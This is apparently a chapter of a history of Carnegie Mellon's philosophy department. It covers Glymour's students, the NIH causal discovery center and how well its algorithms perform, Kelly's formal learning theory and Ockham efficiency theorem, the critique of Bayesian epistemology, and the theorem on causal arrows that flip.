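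### The San Diego students

Carnegie Mellon had kept the Pittsburgh group together with faculty posts for Spirtes and Kelly and grant money for Scheines. The group then grew because Glymour, who had become restless, left for an endowed chair at the University of California, San Diego. He returned after a year because his wife disliked the city, and Sieg, by then the department's head, gave him his old job back. San Diego insisted that he keep teaching there for one quarter a year for three more years, so each spring he taught at Carnegie Mellon on Mondays and Fridays and flew to California in between.

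Glymour had three doctoral students in San Diego, David Danks, Mara Harrell and Joseph Ramsey, who all later joined the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon. Danks became its head, and Harrell became the director of its undergraduate programs. Ramsey, a computer scientist, has been the first author of much of the causal group's later work.

In the memoir, Glymour estimates that "something like 2/3" of the philosophy faculty were then his former doctoral students. Some colleagues worried, understandably in his view, that he might become the department's de facto dictator. He says that this did not happen and that only Spirtes consistently agreed with him.

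His estimate is probably too high. He names Spirtes, Kelly, Scheines, Danks, Harrell and Ramsey as former students who had joined by then. These six would make up two-thirds of a department of nine. Sieg, Seidenfeld and Covey would fill the other three places, leaving no room for logicians such as Awodey and Avigad, or for any linguists. But even half would be an unusual share for one supervisor's former students, so his colleagues had reason to worry.

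### The NIH center and a million variables

In October 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $11 million over four years for a center to apply causal discovery to biomedical data. Cooper, by then at Pitt's medical school, directed the center, and he and Glymour were its principal investigators. Pitt led the project, according to the Pitt Chronicle's *Q&A with Director of Center for Causal Discovery, Gregory Cooper*, but many of the methods came from philosophers. Scheines says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Philosophy Department Partners With Pitt To Maximize Data Science* (2014) that the department had been their main developer. The center began by studying the cell signals that drive cancer, the molecular basis of lung disease, and the connections within the human brain.

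Before the award, Glymour had told a colleague in Statistics that his group could recover causal structure among a million variables, which it had not yet done. He writes that they later did it partly to keep his word. They used a faster version of Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), which starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. When no addition improves the score, it removes edges in the same way.

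Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues (2016), in *A million variables and more*, generated 1,000 cases from a random directed graph with a million variables and a million edges. The relationships were linear, the noise was Gaussian (following a bell curve), and there were no hidden common causes. The search took 11 hours on 120 processors. Of the edges it reported, 93.9% were real, and it found 94.8% of the real ones. It was less accurate about direction. Of the arrowheads it reported, 83.1% were correct, and it found 90.6% of the arrowheads it should have found.

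This is impressive, since only about two in every million pairs of variables had an edge between them. But it was a single run, and the simulation was favorable in other ways. The researchers gave every effect a coefficient of at least 0.5 in size, so there were no very weak effects to miss. They also tested smaller graphs with categorical data. With 30,000 variables and 60,000 arrows, the search found fewer than half the edges.

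In a conference summary, *Fast, Accurate Causal Search Algorithms from the Center for Causal Discovery (CCD)*, Danks, Ramsey and colleagues (2016) claim more than 98% precision for a million variables in under 18 hours. That may refer to another run, but the lower figure in the journal article is the better one to use because it comes with a full description of the test.

The number of variables is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Each variable in the simulation had an edge to only two others on average. Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues (2023) write in *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs* that algorithms generally struggle with just a few hundred variables if these are highly connected, as they are in the brain, one of the center's three problems. *Causal Discovery for fMRI data* likewise describes the fast version of GES as meant for sparse networks and less accurate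 on dense ones.

### How well the methods work now

Causal discovery now works well on simulated data that meet its assumptions, but much less well on real data. In their 2025 paper on hidden causes, Ramsey and colleagues simulated 100 measured variables and ten hidden ones, with linear relationships and 1,000 cases. Counting indirect causes, 82% of the causal relationships inferred by FCI were correct, compared with 93% for FCI Targeted-Testing (FCIT), a new method in Tetrad. FCI runs many independence tests, and in each one noise can make two connected variables look independent. FCIT starts from a graph chosen by its score and runs far fewer tests.

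Neither method reliably identified the hidden causes. When FCI reported that two variables had a hidden common cause, it was right about 4% of the time, and FCIT was never right. LV-Dumb, a deliberately crude method that does not look for hidden causes, did as well as FCIT on the other measures, so FCIT's advantage in this test seems to owe little to finding them. The results for 100 variables do not show how many real causal relationships each method missed.

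*Scalable Causal Discovery from Recursive Nonlinear Data* (2025), also by Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, extends these methods to nonlinear relationships. In simulations with 10 or 20 continuous variables, more than 85% of the reported edges were real, and with the best method often more than 95%. But for each method, they reported the settings whose results came closest to the true graph. A scientist with real data does not have the true graph and could easily choose worse settings.

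Data on signaling proteins provide a rare real-world test because biologists already have an accepted network to compare with the results. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) reports that PC scored about 50% for edges and 34% for arrows on these data, using a scale that combines false findings with missed ones and where 100% is perfect. The test is a little unfair because the accepted network contains a feedback loop and PC is based on the assumption that there are none, but real systems often have feedback.

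Scores on a wider set of benchmarks are also modest. *FoundCause* (2026) reports average scores over 14 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.449 for PC, 0.505 for GES and 0.516 for GRaSP, a newer method that Ramsey helped to develop. The scoring is harsh because it counts an undirected edge as one correct arrow and one false one. On one dataset, GRaSP found all eight edges without adding or reversing any, but scored only 0.842 because it left three undirected, which is the right result when the data cannot determine their direction.

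Results can also depend on the version of an algorithm. *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that an initial run of PC from another software package gave poor directions. The paper traces the problem to that version of PC and uses a variant in Tetrad instead.

Tetrad is free, and scientists have used it on much larger real datasets. Harry Desmond and Ramsey applied FCIT to about 500,000 galaxies and found a plausible causal structure in which mass affects other properties, but nobody knows the true graph.

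A smaller study, of 244 records of forest fires in Algeria, allows a partial check because it included several fire-danger indices calculated from the weather by known formulas. Ramsey and colleagues, who reported it in their paper on nonlinear data, also gave the program some facts in advance, such as that weather cannot affect the month. The program recovered part of the order in which the indices are calculated, but it also drew an arrow from the overall index back to one of the measures used to calculate it.

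## The formal learning theory group

The PC algorithm is guaranteed to succeed eventually, but not by any particular time. Kevin Kelly, who had worked on the causal programs as Glymour's student, made such guarantees his main subject. His field is formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which questions a method can answer correctly as data accumulate.

The field grew out of work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), he argued in 1963 that other methods would detect general patterns more reliably than Rudolf Carnap's rules for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. (Oliver Schulte, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked with Kelly, wrote the entry and revised it in June 2026.) In 1967 Mark Gold asked which languages a learner could identify from examples. Kelly and Glymour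 asked a similar question about scientific theories. Earman (1992), in *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations*, describes it as whether some procedure will eventually find every true theory of a given kind, and avoid every false one, on every possible sequence of evidence, not just the likely ones.

### Zeros and ones

Suppose a machine prints an endless stream of zeros and ones, and an inquirer sees one digit at a time. A method verifies a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually announces that the hypothesis is true whenever it is true, and never does so when it is false. A method refutes a hypothesis with certainty if it verifies the hypothesis's negation with certainty, and it decides the hypothesis with certainty if it does both. Anyone can decide "the third digit is one" with certainty by waiting for three digits.

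If the hypothesis is that every digit is zero, a method can refute it with certainty by waiting for a one, but no method can verify it, because the next digit could be a one however many zeros have appeared.

Deciding in the limit is easier. The method gives an answer after each digit and can change its answer only finitely many times before settling on the right one. It need not indicate when it has settled. To decide in the limit whether every digit is zero, a method can answer yes until a one appears and no from then on. A skeptic who refused to go beyond the evidence would fail if the zeros went on forever, because he would never answer yes.

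No method can decide, even in the limit, whether an infinite stream of zeros and ones contains only finitely many ones. Suppose an opponent who knows the method chooses the digits. The opponent prints zeros until the method answers yes, which a successful method must eventually do, because endless zeros would leave only finitely many ones. The opponent then prints ones until the method answers no, which a successful method must also eventually do, because endless ones would make their number infinite. The opponent then returns to zeros and repeats the cycle. If the method ever stops changing its answer, the opponent keeps printing the same digit and the method is wrong forever. If it never stops, the stream contains infinitely many ones, so the right answer is no, but the method never settles on it. More computing power would not help, because the argument applies to every possible method.

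A method can still succeed in a more limited sense by answering yes after each 0 and no after each 1. If the 1s eventually stop, it settles on yes. If they never stop, it keeps returning to no and so never settles on yes. Learning theorists call this verification in the limit.

Background knowledge can also turn an unsolvable problem into a solvable one. If the inquirer knows that either the ones or the zeros will eventually stop appearing, the same simple method decides the question in the limit. The opponent's trick no longer works, because it may require infinitely many of both.

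### Kelly's seminar and the joint papers

Kelly's seminar on this subject was on offer by July 17, 1987, when Glymour (1987) announced it to an artificial intelligence mailing list in *Philosophy Courses on Artificial Intelligence*. The seminar was weekly and open to graduate students and "sophisticated undergraduates". The main text was *Systems That Learn*, a recent book by Daniel Osherson and others. Students had to carry out a novel research project, and Glymour wrote that "thesis topics abound". He also mentioned his and Kelly's work on theories in logical languages, so they were collaborating before their first joint papers on the subject appeared. A second course by Kelly covered the limits of computable Bayesian reasoning and automated causal modeling.

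*Theory Discovery and the Hypothesis Language* (Kelly, 1988) gave twelve theorems on how the language of a theory affects whether anyone can discover it. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989), Kelly and Glymour examined convergent realism, which they understood as the view that science eventually answers every clear question. They distinguished two standards. Under the stricter one, EA convergence, there is a time after which the scientist has the complete truth. Under AE convergence, the scientist settles each sentence by some time, but there may be no time by which every sentence is settled. For example, someone reading a stream of digits can settle each digit when it arrives without ever being able to predict the whole stream.

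They then varied the language in which the scientist states theories, for instance by adding relations between objects or more layers of "all" and "some". A richer language made convergence harder. For nearly every combination of features, they determined which standards a scientist could meet, with and without a restriction to computable methods.

Their first papers assumed that evidence consists of particular facts, but scientists often start from laws. In *Induction from the General to the More General*, Kelly therefore studied how much more general a theory can be than the laws it is inferred from. He and Glymour also developed what Carnegie Mellon's *Computational Epistemology* calls relativistic learning theory, in which the truth depends partly on the inquirer. This let them ask what science could achieve even if truth were not independent of us, as some philosophers claim.

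Their essay "Thoroughly Modern Meno", in the volume Earman edited, applies the approach to a puzzle from Plato, in which Meno asks Socrates how he could recognize the definition of virtue if he found it. Kelly and Glymour supposed that Socrates sees examples and non-examples of virtue, and that a definition is a list of features that all and only virtuous things have. They proved that Socrates cannot be certain of having found the definition, because whatever he has seen, some possible world agrees with it but makes the definition false. However, he can sometimes be certain that no such definition exists. If he knows the finite list of features that might appear in it, there are only finitely many candidates, and he may see a counterexample to each.

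Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) gave a general account of which problems are solvable. One of its theorems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that a method can find the true hypothesis in the limit exactly when each hypothesis in the list is equivalent to a finite or countable series of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". "Finitely many ones" meets this condition because it means "no ones, or at most one, or at most two", and so on, and a method could refute each of these. "Infinitely many ones" does not meet it, so no method can decide between the two.

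The book also used topology, a branch of mathematics that studies, among other things, how closely points can approach a set. Verifiable hypotheses obey the axioms for what topologists call open sets. If each of infinitely many hypotheses is verifiable, so is the claim that at least one of them is true, but the claim that all of them are true may not be. For example, a method can verify that any particular digit in an infinite sequence is zero, but not that every digit is. Topology gave Kelly a way to prove results about inquiry without tying them to one language.

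### Ockham's razor and the short run

A method could keep predicting for its first million digits that a one will appear, and still converge to the right answer in the limit. Wesley Salmon objected in 1991 that convergence in the limit is therefore compatible with any crazy behavior in the short run. Glymour told Sprenger that Salmon had taken a gamble on admitting him to graduate school.

In reply, Kelly compared methods by how often they retract their conclusions. Suppose an inquirer knows that the stream contains finitely many ones and wants to know how many. An inquirer who follows Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, answers with the number seen so far. If there is exactly one, this method starts with "none" and changes its answer once. Another method might start with "one" before seeing any. If only zeros appear, it must eventually switch to "none", because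 otherwise it would be wrong forever if the stream contained no ones. If a one then appears, it must switch back, so it retracts twice where the simpler method retracts once.

Kelly and his colleagues call the general result the Ockham efficiency theorem. It does not assume that the world is simple. Kelly explains on his university web page, *Kevin T. Kelly*, that he borrowed from computer science the idea that a procedure is justified if one can prove that no other could do better.

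In *Methodism and Ockham's Razor*, the blogger gsganden (2012) describes a similar example and points out that the theorem compares only worst cases. A method that starts with "one" could, by luck, never retract. The theorem also gives no reason to think that the simplest answer is probably true, which is a serious limitation for someone choosing a theory to act on tomorrow.

The reply also answers only part of Salmon's objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding the aim of few retractions gives a complete prescription for the short run. But a theorem in the same entry implies that a method can withhold an answer and still make as few retractions as possible. Retraction counts therefore rule out bizarre guesses but don't determine how long to wait before making a sensible one.

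Kelly later worked with Konstantin Genin on a worse kind of retraction, giving up a true hypothesis for a false one. Genin studied a statistical version in his 2018 Carnegie Mellon dissertation. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of correctly showing that a vaccine works, but a trial of 1,500 using the same statistical method has only an 80% chance. Genin found that common statistical methods are prone to such drops, and showed that researchers can often keep them below a chosen size.

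The National Science Foundation supported the work on Ockham's razor, and the John Templeton Foundation later gave it a three-year grant. Kelly also directed the department's Center for Formal Epistemology, which brought in visiting fellows and held workshops. Carnegie Mellon University's *Department of Philosophy Lectures and Colloquia* (2011) lists a November 2011 workshop at which he and his collaborator Hanti Lin joined specialists in the meaning of questions to discuss how questions guide conversation and inquiry. Even so, *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) describes the tradition of judging methods by convergence as "nearly lost" in contemporary philosophy, though prominent in statistics and machine learning.

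### The dispute over Bayesian epistemology

Bayesian epistemologists hold that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that the person updates them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Glymour published "Why I Am Not a Bayesian" in 1980, and in 2013 he told Sprenger that he had not changed his mind. He often used Bayesian statistics and objected only to Bayesian epistemology.

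One of Glymour's complaints was that Bayesian epistemologists ignore computability. The laws of probability require a person to be certain of every logical truth, but Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it is a logical truth. Glymour drew on work by Marc Snir and Gaifman, whom he had praised in the Manifesto. He argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to every statement in a language to which this result applies must give probability zero to an uncomputable set of statements that could be true, and he saw no reason to call this a rational ideal.

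He also thought that Bayesians did not pay enough attention to how little their convergence theorems guarantee. In the example of the stream of digits, a Bayesian can be certain, by her own probabilities, that her beliefs will converge on the truth about whether there are finitely many ones. No method succeeds on every stream, but she can be certain because she gives a total probability of zero to the streams on which she would fail. She may reply that such streams would be a freakish coincidence, but she assumed this before seeing any data.

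Kelly and Schulte strengthened the complaint about computability in 1995. Bayesians must reject a hypothesis as soon as the evidence contradicts it. But if the hypothesis is complicated enough, an inquirer with limited powers of computation may not notice the contradiction until more data arrive. Kelly and Schulte proved that for some hypotheses, insisting on immediate rejection prevents such an inquirer from reliably finding the truth, even though a method that allows delay would succeed.

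Without limits on computation, the case against the Bayesians is weaker. The philosopher John Earman conjectured that whenever a reliable method exists, a reliable Bayesian one does too. Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for problems with only two possible kinds of observation, such as green and blue emeralds. The general case remained open in 2026, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

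Seidenfeld, one of Glymour's first appointments, worked on Bayesian foundations. Carnegie Mellon credits him with groundbreaking work on when several Bayesians' opinions converge. This differs from Kelly's question, since people can come to agree on something false. But Seidenfeld also wanted to know what Bayesian reasoning can and cannot guarantee, and he pursued that question without giving up the framework. Glymour evidently did not require colleagues to share his view of Bayesianism.

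### Causal conclusions that flip

The work of the learning theorists and the causal group overlapped most directly in a theorem by Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson, also of the department. In *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012), they proved that any method that converges on the right causal graph may have to reverse the direction of an arrow repeatedly as samples grow.

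Suppose X and Y seem independent and each is correlated with Z. As in the lawn example, PC concludes that X causes Z. A larger sample then reveals a very weak correlation between X and Y, which removes the reason for that conclusion. An even larger sample shows that a fourth variable, V, which had seemed unconnected to anything, is weakly correlated with X but not with Z. If X caused Z, V should be correlated with Z too, so PC now concludes that Z causes X.

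No other method can avoid this problem, for much the same reason that none can decide whether a sequence contains finitely many ones. If the simpler graph is true, a method that converges must eventually report it with high probability. But at that sample size, a graph with a few extra, very weak effects would produce almost the same data, so the method would report the simpler graph for it too. If the more complicated graph is true, the method must later change its answer. The number of possible reversals depends on how many variables still seem unconnected, and researchers can always measure more variables.

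The reversals matter in practice because the correlation between X and Z can be strong throughout. If a large randomized trial misses an effect, the effect is probably small. But if a researcher gets the arrow between X and Z backwards, changing X might have no effect on Z when she expected a large one.

The theorem covers linear models with Gaussian noise and models with discrete variables, provided any such graph might be true. A researcher who already knows that Z comes after X can rule out the reversal in the example. Some methods for other kinds of data can also avoid reversals, but only by giving no answer until the data clearly depart from the linear Gaussian case. Spirtes and Jiji Zhang had proposed excluding reversals by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. The stronger version rules out cases like the example, where X and Y look independent at first because Y affects X in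 two ways that nearly cancel. Near-cancellation can be common, however, which makes the assumption risky.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argued that, since some reversals are unavoidable, the best causal discovery methods are those that make no more of them than necessary. They did not conclude that researchers should abandon causal discovery. They tested four algorithms in Tetrad on data from a known graph, with 100 trials at each sample size. PC, FCI and a more cautious version of PC called CPC all found the true direction, reversed it and then returned to it. GES did the same after they slightly changed the strengths of the effects. They had designed the graph to produce reversals, so the test shows that reversals can happen but not how often they occur in real research.

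PC and FCI also made an extra retraction. At a sample size of about 10,000, they often chose a direction when the data fitted both equally well. Ramsey found that this happened because they skipped some independence tests to save time. CPC, which he had developed with Zhang and Spirtes in 2006, ran the extra checks and avoided the mistake.
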